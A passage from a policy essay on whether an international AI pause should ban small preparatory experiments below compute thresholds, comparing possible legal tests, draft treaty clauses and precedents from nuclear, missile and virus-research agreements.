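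They think a licensing system has better prospects. Officials would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly, applicants could appeal to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because no existing agency has the authority. This is a reason to require approval for larger runs rather than secrecy about ideas. Licensing would not help much with experiments small enough to run at home, since nobody could issue licences for all of them.

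Even a lawful ban could give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing auditors inside some organisations. They think penalties may need to be severe, and they concede that a government could abuse the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. Carlsmith, who supports slowing AI, thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would quickly become "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips.

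Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a reason to stop the race, but a pause could stop it by limiting large training runs and still allow research. Their better reply is that unrestricted research would eventually require more surveillance, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. If inspectors began with clusters of 10,000 H100s and methods improved threefold a year, they would be watching clusters of about 1,100 after two years and single chips after ten. A permissive rule is therefore probably less intrusive if a pause lasts two years, but a ban on research may be less intrusive if the pause lasts decades, as MIRI thinks it might have to.

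Time limits and published rules would reduce the danger of abuse. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, openness about how the system works and oversight by several independent bodies. Governments could also restrict only the most dangerous methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes restricting the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, but lists the drawbacks of protecting them as an open question, including how much working in secure rooms slows government projects. A narrow secrecy rule would leave most researchers free to publish. Officials would still have to decide which discoveries were dangerous, and researchers could hardly challenge those decisions in public without revealing the discoveries.

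### Uneven enforcement and where the work would go

Inspectors can visit companies and universities that declare their work, but they are much less likely to find a few people working privately with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but concede that smaller ones might involve only a few researchers and widely available hardware. If so, a ban on small experiments would mostly stop law-abiding researchers, and the remaining work would move to people who ignore the ban.

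In the *Progressive* case, the magazine obeyed the court but others kept spreading the information, so the order restrained only the publisher the government had sued and didn't keep the information secret. Mark and Scher think AI research would be even harder to restrict, because researchers can share their results from personal computers and can also start developing AI on them.

Research could also move abroad. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, argued in 2023 that the researchers who left for countries without one would tend to be those who cared least about safety. A ban could then lead cautious researchers to stop or change fields, while others continued where safety rules were weaker and outsiders could see less of their work.

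The size of this effect depends on how many countries join the pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A ban on experiments in one country would therefore give up a lot of research for little delay. If the ban covered both countries, displaced researchers would have far fewer places to go that had enough chips and money.

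To close the remaining gaps, the draft treaty would hold each country responsible for its part in a banned project, even if a company in one country hired someone in another to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues also point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to do something else might work better than threatening them, particularly since the few hundred who matter most are also the ones the organizers of a secret project would most want to hire. This would be expensive, because those researchers earn far more than Soviet physicists did.

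An imperfectly enforced ban would still be useful because it would deter most researchers. But the remaining violators would matter more than under most laws. When a few people evade taxes, the government still collects everyone else's, whereas a single secret project with a good enough method could defeat the purpose of a pause.

Unfair burdens could also reduce support for a pause. Carlsmith worries that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He thinks countries are less likely to adopt rules that don't provide for harmless uses or for resuming development, though he admits that a complete shutdown would be simpler. Fist and Khan fear that a crisis could push politicians into "draconian" measures, and give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also stop computation that helps the economy. They want the government to prepare targeted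 limits in advance.

Researchers' support is especially valuable because the draft relies on them to answer inspectors' questions honestly and report violations. It also offers whistleblowers asylum. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have asked for tools to slow AI development. Some of them might not support a rule that ended their own careers, and a researcher who thinks a rule is foolish has less reason to report a colleague who breaks it.

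A ban limited to work that inspectors can detect would treat people more evenly. It could cover large clusters and the medium-sized runs near the top of a scaling ladder, while leaving experiments on a few chips legal everywhere. Honest developers could keep up with the small-scale work of any secret project, and fewer researchers would have a reason to leave. But everyone's methods would continue to improve, which supporters of a broader ban want to prevent.

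## Whether preparation can be told apart from ordinary research

A pause that bans preparatory research but allows other small experiments needs a test to tell them apart. Both can be the same size, so the test would have to use something else, such as why people ran the experiment or what they did with the results.

### Six hard cases

A good test should give sensible answers about experiments like these:

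- **Optimizer.** A doctoral student compares a new optimizer with AdamW on a language model with 100 million parameters, then publishes the results and the code.
- **Sweep.** An engineer at a frontier company trains a language model with 40 million parameters at 20 different learning rates and records the best one. The company makes small models for phones as well as very large ones.
- **Ladder.** Another team at the company trains an ordinary Transformer at five sizes, from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, to find out whether larger models memorise more of their training text.
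- **Interpretability.** The company's safety researchers study how a model's weights produce its answers. They remove parts of a small model one at a time to learn how it copies names from earlier in a text, and discover that a cheaper part can do the same job. This gives them a better architecture.
- **Serving.** Engineers write faster code for running a finished model. Its weights and answers stay the same, but serving customers takes a fifth fewer chips.
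- **Filtering.** Researchers pre-train two models that differ only in whether the training text includes material on biological weapons, and publish what they find.

All six fit below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the serving case involves no training at all.

### Five possible tests

Each test below is a statement. If it is true of an experiment, the experiment counts as preparatory research under that test.

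1. **Purpose:** the people who planned or paid for the experiment meant to use its results in a later run above the threshold.
2. **Subject:** the experiment asks how to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.
3. **Novelty:** at least one of its training runs uses a method that wasn't publicly known when the pause began.
4. **Pattern:** it includes three or more runs that share a recipe and increase in size, so that someone could extrapolate from them to a run above the threshold.
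5. **Destination:** a developer keeps the results to itself and uses them in its next large model.

Judging an experiment by its purpose comes closest to what most people mean by preparation, and courts judge intentions all the time. The evidence might be a budget that charges the experiment to the next large model, messages between engineers, or a colleague's testimony. But an engineer who tests learning rates on small models can truthfully say that the company needs the result for its phone models, even though the same result may help with a large one. A purpose test also permits work that helps developers unintentionally. A student may have no plans for a large training run, but any developer can read the student's thesis. And once companies know that inspectors look for written reasons, they will write fewer of them down.

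An inspector can judge an experiment's subject from the research plan and code, without asking about motives. If it's unclear whether a method is general, the inspector can try it on an unrelated task. Judging by subject works poorly for general methods that come out of applied research, as the Transformer did. It misses work that applies known methods without improving them, which includes most hyperparameter sweeps and scaling ladders. It also doesn't distinguish between a student and a frontier company running the same experiment.

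To apply the novelty test, inspectors would compare each run's code with a record of known methods, perhaps an approved-methods list. Deciding what is new is hard. Moonshot made Muon work in larger models partly by adding weight decay, a technique decades older than Muon, and the result could be one new method or a combination of two known ones. If every new combination counts as novel, almost every experiment is novel, but if none does, researchers can make a lot of progress by recombining old parts. A company that invented an unpublished method before the pause would also have to reveal it to prove that it did. Even a perfect record wouldn't help with a sweep or a ladder, which can use only known methods.

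The pattern test checks for the series of runs at increasing sizes that developers use to predict how a large run will perform. Logs would show the sizes of the runs, and a curve extended to 10²⁵ FLOP would be strong evidence of preparation. But scientists run the same kind of series whenever they want to know whether something changes with scale, as in the data-poisoning study. Training programs also routinely record the loss, so the team studying memorisation would collect the data for a scaling curve even if it didn't intend to. A developer trying to avoid the test could divide the five sizes among several teams and fit the curve months later. It could also rescale the learning rate as Yang and colleagues did and tune its large model using a single small size, which would leave no series to detect.

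Inspectors can judge research by its destination, meaning what the developer did with the result, without guessing the developer's intentions. Publication shows that the developer didn't keep the result to itself, and the code and settings of its next large model would show whether it used the result. But inspectors couldn't examine that model until the pause ended or somebody broke it. Publication also doesn't make a result harmless, because people working on a secret project can read it too. And some researchers have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a full list of the documents removed by a biological-weapons filter would help someone trying to build such a weapon.

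The table applies the tests to the six cases, using what an inspector could plausibly find out during the pause. "Yes" means the experiment counts as preparatory.

| Case | Purpose | Subject | Novelty | Pattern | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sweep | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Ladder | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Interpretability | No | No, then yes | No, then yes | No | Unclear |
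| Serving | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Filtering | No | No | Unclear | No | No |

The student is the least able to train a frontier model but is the only one with two definite yeses. The sweep has none, although it could determine one of the most important settings for the company's next large run. Combining the tests doesn't solve this. A rule that required a yes on both subject and destination would clear all three, including the sweep and the ladder. A rule that required only one yes on any test would catch the ladder and the student but miss the sweep.

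The verdict on filtering depends on whether a new filter counts as a new method, given that developers have filtered training text for years. The serving case is uncertain because of reinforcement learning. If generating the model's attempts takes three-quarters of the chip time in a reinforcement-learning run, and the new code works as well there as it does for customers, the run would need 15% less chip time. Engineers who only wanted to reduce the company's bills would also have made its next model cheaper to train.

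### Research that serves both safety and capability

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a real counterpart to the interpretability case. The inventors of H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a 2022 architecture that can handle longer texts than a Transformer, drew on interpretability research. Earlier that year, researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The inventors of H3 used this kind of copying as a task for small models, saw that existing alternatives to the Transformer did badly at it, and designed a layer that did well.

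H3 didn't replace the Transformer, but Mamba, a better-known architecture from 2023, built on it. Several companies have since released models that combine Mamba layers with ordinary attention. An official reviewing the original interpretability study would have had to foresee a different group's architecture, its successor, and the companies' decision to use that successor.

Christopher Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has written that the company doesn't treat any research area as "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Anthropic's experts know much more about their own work than a regulator would. If they have to decide case by case, after seeing the results, a regulator is unlikely to do better with a list of safe subjects.

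The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion when it designed its proposal to reserve part of each company's computation for safety research. It thinks it would be very hard for regulators to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators about what their experiments are for and most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability work. Its proposal would therefore rely mainly on compulsory publication.

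Better access for auditors would solve only one of these problems. In the sweep and ladder cases, somebody at the company may know that the results are for the next large model, and an auditor who could read internal messages might find out. In the interpretability case, an auditor could read everything and learn nothing useful, because the researchers didn't know they would find a better architecture.

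The other cases fit the AI Futures Project's reasoning less well. The student's optimizer study is capability research, so a regulator could classify it easily, but the classification would be of little help in judging how dangerous the study is. The filtering study is mainly safety research, although someone could adapt the filter to select text that makes models more capable. The serving work is neither safety research nor an attempt to build a better model, so under a rule with only two categories, a regulator would have to put it in one that doesn't fit.

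When the AI Futures Project modelled its plan, it assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of a company's computation on them directly. The plan also leaves 5% for capability research, so on that assumption about half the effective effort on capabilities would come from work that companies had correctly labelled as safety research. Although the figure for safety research is assumed rather than measured, it shows that companies may still do a lot of preparation even when they label their research accurately.

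As an alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using its safety researchers' discoveries in its frontier models. Regulators would adjust the required amount of safety research accordingly. This resembles the destination test. Auditors would still need a result to assess, but they would estimate its value before anyone used it.

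### Two versions of Article VIII

Two draft treaties are attempts to put the distinction into law. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a revised version of it. Both cover research in Article VIII, but they differ considerably in scope. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which both drafts define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

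| Clause | *If Anyone Builds It, Article VIII* | Scher and colleagues, Article VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Stop research that advances the frontier or undermines the treaty | Restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed |
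| Training outside large data centres | All decentralized methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that evade the training limits |
| AI without machine learning | All research | Research that meets the overall aim |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same |
| Applied research | No exemption | Exempt if it doesn't advance general abilities toward ASI |

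Both drafts rely mainly on the subject of the research. They assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so purpose doesn't have to be proved, but this assumption doesn't apply to experiments within the limits. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the November agreement also uses a novelty test based on a list of approved methods. Neither draft contains a pattern test. Publication counts in a developer's favour under the destination test, but both drafts forbid publishing banned research.

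Article II of the book's treaty defines the "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, including architectures, optimizers, data curation and ways of dividing work among chips. It excludes methods that don't change a trained model's weights, such as better prompts. The November agreement keeps this definition, but its Article VIII refers to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", so it's unclear how far the old list still applies.

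The two drafts would probably treat the six cases as follows.

| Case | *If Anyone Builds It* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Restricted if it beats existing optimizers | Restricted if the saving is dramatic |
| Sweep | Unclear, since a better setting may not be a better method | Probably unrestricted |
| Ladder | Probably unrestricted, since it measures known methods | Probably unrestricted |
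| Interpretability | The new architecture is restricted, but not the original study | The new architecture is restricted if the gain is large |
| Serving | Unrestricted if the weights stay the same | Probably unrestricted |
| Filtering | Probably unrestricted, since it removes an ability | Probably unrestricted |

The optimizer case depends on how large the saving has to be. A new optimizer that saves 10% of the computation would count under the book's treaty, which covers any gain in efficiency, but 10% is hardly "dramatic". Yet eleven such savings, if they don't overlap, would cut the computation needed for training to about a third. Scher and colleagues give this rate of progress per year as a reason for restricting research. An official who judged each study separately could allow all eleven. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that a ban would have to cover all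 research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is much broader than the clause.

The serving case shows a similar mismatch. The book's treaty mentions the efficiency of "deployment, or use", but only for methods within its definition. That definition excludes faster code that leaves the weights unchanged but probably includes compressing a model by rounding its weights, although both reduce the number of chips needed to serve customers. The November clause covers only training methods, but the notes list better algorithms for running models among the advances a ban would need to stop.

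Both drafts count "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs, though neither defines "large-scale". Counting a search as a training run suggests that inspectors should add up the computation used by all the runs in it. The engineer's 20 runs would total about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, far below the 10²² FLOP at which runs need approval. A search with 100 runs of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each would exceed that level, even though no single run would come close.

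Officials would still need judgment to apply the November agreement's exemption for applied research. If the engineer were tuning a model to transcribe doctors' notes, the work would be exempt only if it didn't advance general abilities toward ASI. An official would have to decide whether it did, and applying the restriction would require the same decision.

### Who decides what the words mean

Restricted research isn't necessarily forbidden. Under both drafts, a Research Controls division sorts it into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research, which may not. Neither draft says which kinds of research belong in which group. The student might only have to let officials see the work, or might have to stop. (In his later paper on verification, Scher uses "restricted research" for the banned part alone, and leaves the question of what to ban outside the paper's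 scope.)

The division can also interpret the categories and change them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as a body, staffed by representatives from each signatory, that "owns and updates" the restrictions. Its decisions would therefore determine much of what "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" mean in practice. This flexibility is reasonable because nobody can list in advance the methods that researchers haven't invented yet. But it also means that researchers couldn't tell from the treaty alone whether they may do an experiment.

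If waiting would create a security risk, the drafts let the head of the treaty organisation change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change lasts only 30 days without approval. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, approval comes from a council of 15 countries, which tries for 24 hours to reach a consensus and then takes a majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six countries could approve the change if only ten attended and voted.

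Under the November agreement, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block a decision. If the head of the organisation restricted a newly discovered training method and either country objected, the restriction would expire after 30 days. Each country would have an incentive to object if its own companies had discovered the method.

### What an official can judge beforehand

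Officials can apply the subject, novelty and pattern tests before an experiment, using the research plan, the code and a list of proposed runs. Scher suggests that organisations doing work close to the banned kind register their plans in advance, with much of the review automated to keep it quick. This would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also remove an excuse, because a violation would mean that either the reviewers had made a mistake or someone had bypassed them. But Scher acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

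Advance review therefore covers what a researcher plans to study, but not what the study finds. The interpretability study would pass all three tests at the start and fail two of them once the team began training with the new part. For such cases, *Article IX* of the book's treaty and the November agreement both require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries of restricted methods. An honest team would report its architecture and might then have to stop working on it. A less honest team could say nothing, and officials would have no particular reason to ask, since they had approved an ordinary interpretability study.

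Researchers can state their purpose beforehand, but most of the evidence that would contradict them comes later, from internal documents or from a large run that uses the results. Judging research by where its results are used means waiting for the large run itself. Companies that expect an investigation after the pause may be less willing to prepare during it, but the investigation can't remove an improvement from a finished model or erase what the people who discovered it know.

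Officials also can't know how large an improvement is until they have results, often at several scales. The best optimizers in Wen and colleagues' comparison lost much of their advantage as models grew, whereas the Transformer's advantage increased. To find out whether the student's optimizer would "dramatically" reduce the computation needed for a frontier model, officials would have to train models of several sizes with it and extrapolate. This procedure, called a scaling ladder, is the preparatory work that a developer would otherwise have had to do.

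## How earlier treaties and moratoria treated preparatory research

Negotiators in other fields have also had to decide whether a ban on something dangerous should cover the work that leads up to it. Three arms-control agreements and an American moratorium on virus research treated this preparatory work in different ways.

| Measure | What it stopped | Preparation it allowed | Preparation it forbade |
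|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Weapon design, simulation, readying a test site | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | Laboratory research | Field tests of mobile and space-based systems, and some large radars |
| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Uranium enrichment beyond set limits | Small-scale work on a few types of centrifuge | Work on other types, and computer models of nuclear bombs |
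| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | New federal money for experiments likely to make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Work on isolated genes, computer models | None |

### Nuclear test explosions

The test-ban treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. Some countries had considered using nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals, but any explosion can teach weapon designers something. The US government's commentary on the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Article I*, explains that an exception for peaceful explosions would have let countries gain military benefits under a pretence. China argued for such an exception during much of the negotiations but eventually dropped the demand. Because the treaty has no such exception, inspectors don't have to judge an explosion's purpose, a judgment that is very hard to make about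 AI experiments.

Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for tests as well, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. According to the American commentary, negotiators rejected this as unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing quickly if it ever withdrew from the treaty, and a ban on preparations might have prevented that. A government that expected an AI pause to collapse would have the same reason to defend small experiments.

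Preparing a test doesn't violate the treaty, but a country that sees another preparing one can ask for an explanation under the treaty or go to the UN Security Council.

Negotiators argued longer about how small a nuclear explosion had to be to fall outside the ban. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to be allowed some very small ones. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests and wanted to forbid any test that released nuclear energy, while Indonesia wanted to ban non-explosive weapon tests too. In 1995 the Pentagon was still urging a limit equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. On 10 August that year France dropped its demand for a threshold, and the Acronym Institute reports that President Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield ban" the next day.

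Under this standard, countries may still carry out subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress a little plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments keep k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, below 1. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 fissions cause 900 more, those cause 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 in all. If k is 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains nearly 14 million. Subcritical experiments release some nuclear energy, but the United States and the other negotiators didn't regard that as an explosion.

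The treaty doesn't define an explosion, because the United States thought a technical definition would cause more trouble than it prevented. American officials also consider it lawful to fuse tiny pellets of fuel with lasers. One such experiment in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules, about as much energy as 750 grams of TNT.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries haven't ratified it. Most countries observe it anyway, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only one to announce a nuclear test. The United States has meanwhile carried out more than 30 subcritical experiments and maintains its weapons using simulations and data from over a thousand past explosions. Lawful research therefore hasn't made the ban useless, although countries that ran more tests benefit more from it. The ban is weakest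 against tests with very small nuclear yields. Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of conducting such tests, which distant monitoring stations can't easily confirm or rule out.

### Missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 200 launchers and interceptors each, divided between two sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also banned them from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side feared that a nationwide defence would lead the other to think it could survive a nuclear war.

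The treaty doesn't define where research ends and development begins. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate in 1972 that development started when a prototype or a "breadboard" (a rough working model) left the laboratory for field testing, and that the Soviet delegation understood the word the same way. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* summarizes his testimony as meaning that development begins when testing begins.

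Smith told the Senate that verification was an important reason for choosing this point. Neither country could send inspectors to the other's laboratories. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, each relied on what the treaty calls national technical means. These include satellites and radar, which can observe a missile range but not work inside a laboratory.

Negotiators did restrict preparation when it was large and slow. The treaty barred both sides from laying the groundwork for a nationwide defence and limited where they could put large early-warning radars, which took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far from where the treaty allowed one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

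The definition of development in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty became contested when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to find ways of shooting down missiles, partly from space. In October 1985 his administration announced a broader reading of the treaty, arguing that the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972, so the United States could test newer ones, such as lasers, even in space.

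The broad reading relied on a supplement to the treaty, Agreed Statement D, in which the two sides agreed to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper supporting the missile-defence programme, argued that the statement would be unnecessary if the treaty already covered those systems. Defenders of the narrow reading replied that its purpose was to stop the two sides from deploying new kinds of fixed, land-based defence without further agreement.

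The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad reading, argued that the narrow one prevented scientists from realistically testing anything except fixed, land-based systems. The administration kept its programme within the narrow reading for the time being, partly by testing parts that couldn't do the job of a complete component. This resembles splitting a large training run into pieces that each fall below a threshold. Congress restricted funding to tests that fitted the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

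Smith's definition was a good guide to what could be verified, but it was in Senate testimony rather than the treaty. When a government wanted to do something the definition ruled out, its lawyers could reopen the question of what the treaty prohibited.

### Centrifuges and computer models

Iran promised never to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In July 2015 it accepted further limits in the *JCPOA*, an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) attached the full text. American officials said the agreement would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

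Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Better centrifuges shorten breakout time, just as better training methods do. If a new centrifuge does five times the work of an old one, a country needs only a fifth as many and can hide them in a smaller plant.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, Iran could test only four advanced types of centrifuge with uranium for ten years, singly or in small groups. It also had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from these experiments back together. Iran could therefore learn how well a machine worked without stockpiling enriched uranium. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, count the machines and measure the uranium. The limits were temporary, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* describes how the agreement would have let Iran move gradually to a full commercial programme.

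Section T of the agreement's first annex was quite different. It forbade Iran to:

- design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- make or use systems that set off explosives at many points at once, if they suit a nuclear device;
- make or use certain high-speed and X-ray cameras for studying such explosions;
- make or use neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start a chain reaction.

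The explosives and cameras have civilian uses, so a joint commission could approve them for other purposes, subject to monitoring. Section T did not allow such approval for the computer models. Such modelling was a real concern, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, had concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

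In September 2017 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that his agency had limited tools for verifying Section T. He said Iran had promised to make declarations or give inspectors access in other parts of the agreement, but he saw no such promise in that section. Russia thought the section was outside the agency's mandate. The American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused some countries of trying to shield Iran from inspections. Supporters of inspection could point out that the agreement asks the IAEA to monitor and verify Iran's nuclear-related measures in general, which would include those in Section T, but this general mandate doesn't specify which computers to inspect.

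*Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, a report by the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security, alleges that Iran did relevant modelling after the agreement took effect. The institute notes that such work is easy to disguise with cover stories that are hard for outsiders to assess. In June 2024 Axios reported that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining computer modelling of unclear purpose by Iranian scientists. So even when intelligence agencies find suspicious work, they may not be able to establish a violation.

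The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. Iran installed more advanced centrifuges, and European governments complained that the knowledge its engineers gained from them was irreversible. The engineers would still have known how to build the machines even if Iran had put them back in storage.

### Virus experiments

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new or stronger abilities. Accidents at federal laboratories had alarmed officials, and scientists were still arguing about experiments that had made a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily between ferrets.

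HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) defined its scope by expected results, covering projects that could reasonably be anticipated to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease in mammals, or spread among them more easily, through the respiratory route. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have that effect.

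A month later, in answer to researchers' questions, HHS explained that the pause didn't apply to isolated genes, because they don't produce an infectious virus. HHS also allowed computer modelling, unless it was part of an experiment with the real viruses. Scientists could therefore do much of the work that might lead to a forbidden experiment. They could even apply for money to do the experiment itself. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the agency kept accepting such applications and could steer researchers towards experiments that the pause didn't cover.

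The definition soon stopped work that few people thought dangerous. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina was trying to alter the MERS virus to make mice ill, so he could test vaccines and drugs on them. He had to stop because the rule covered increased danger to any mammal. He told WFDD that mice don't sneeze, and that adapting the virus to mice made it less able to infect human cells. NIH replied that a virus more harmful to mammals might also be more harmful to people. According to KCUR (2014), another researcher was ordered to stop projects that included tracking flu viruses already in circulation, although the government had said it didn't intend to interrupt such work.

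The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) records that NIH first sent 18 letters to researchers at 14 institutions. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security. Two months into the pause, NIH exempted five projects on MERS in mice and two on flu, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported that Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, supported letting the coronavirus work resume because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in people. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done some of the bird flu experiments, didn't request an exemption but asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue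 the rest.

By the end of the US moratorium on funding high-risk virus research, officials had exempted 10 of the 21 projects they had paused, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. They had planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it lasted more than three years, until December 2017.

One case remained in dispute long afterwards. NIH (2016) warned the EcoHealth Alliance that the pause might cover its research on bat coronaviruses. In one experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight other coronaviruses and put them into a bat virus. The modified virus could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause didn't apply, and defenders of the work pointed out that the original virus could already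 infect human cells. Critics said the pause should have covered the experiment. Both sides knew what the researchers had done but disagreed about whether it counted as an enhancement.

An American policy published in July 2026 is meant to leave fewer gaps. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain dangerous outcomes (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). It still generally permits purely computational work (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Even some scientists who want tighter regulation find the wording vague (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

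### What negotiators could see

Most of these limits depended partly on what could be verified. The test ban applies to explosions, which seismometers can detect, and the ABM Treaty's ban on development began with field tests that satellites could observe. The limits on Iran's centrifuges covered earlier stages of research, but only because inspectors could enter the buildings where it took place.

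During the American virus pause, officials could find projects without satellites or inspectors because scientists had to describe their experiments when they applied for government funding. The pause didn't cover privately funded work. A 2023 study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens. A similar rule for AI would reach universities with government grants but hardly affect frontier companies, which pay for their own experiments.

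Section T is the clearest example of negotiators banning preparatory work that they had little hope of observing. The ban had two advantages. It placed almost no burden on honest scientists, since hardly anyone has an innocent reason to simulate a nuclear bomb. And if a defector or a stolen document revealed such a simulation, other governments wouldn't have to prove that Iran meant to build the bomb. A ban on learning-rate sweeps would have neither advantage, because they have many innocent uses.

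Section T was also one-sided. Iran had already given up the right to nuclear weapons, and the countries negotiating with it did not agree to limit their own computer modeling. When the nuclear powers negotiated limits on themselves in the test ban, they kept their simulations. The United States and China would negotiate an AI pause as rivals with much the same interests in continuing research, so the test ban is probably a better guide to what they would accept. Scher and colleagues, who discuss treaty precedents alongside their draft, ask both countries to accept tighter limits on research than the nuclear powers accepted in the test ban.

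### Why small AI experiments are different

A nuclear weapons programme eventually needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and someone making a virus more dangerous needs the virus and a laboratory to grow it. A small AI experiment needs no distinctive material or site. The same chip could run a one-billion-parameter test for half the week and serve customers for the rest, so inspectors can't find such experiments by looking for unusual equipment.

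The medium-sized trial before a frontier run is more like a missile test. In the earlier example it would take about five days on 20,000 H100s. A rule modelled on the ABM Treaty would ban development from that point on and allow smaller experiments. Unlike a missile test, which happens in the open, a training run happens inside a data centre that may look the same from orbit whatever its chips are doing. The two sides would therefore need much more access to each other's facilities than they had in 1972.

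The results of AI experiments are also much easier to copy and use. Iran's engineers could remember how to build a better centrifuge, but they still had to make thousands of them and feed them uranium. An AI developer can send a better optimizer or a list of settings to another laboratory in seconds, and anyone with enough ordinary AI chips can use it immediately. Weapon designers learn from a nuclear test only whether a weapon works, and must still build their arsenal. A training run produces the finished model, so a developer that has done its preparation needs only one forbidden run.

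## Rules used or proposed for work below the threshold

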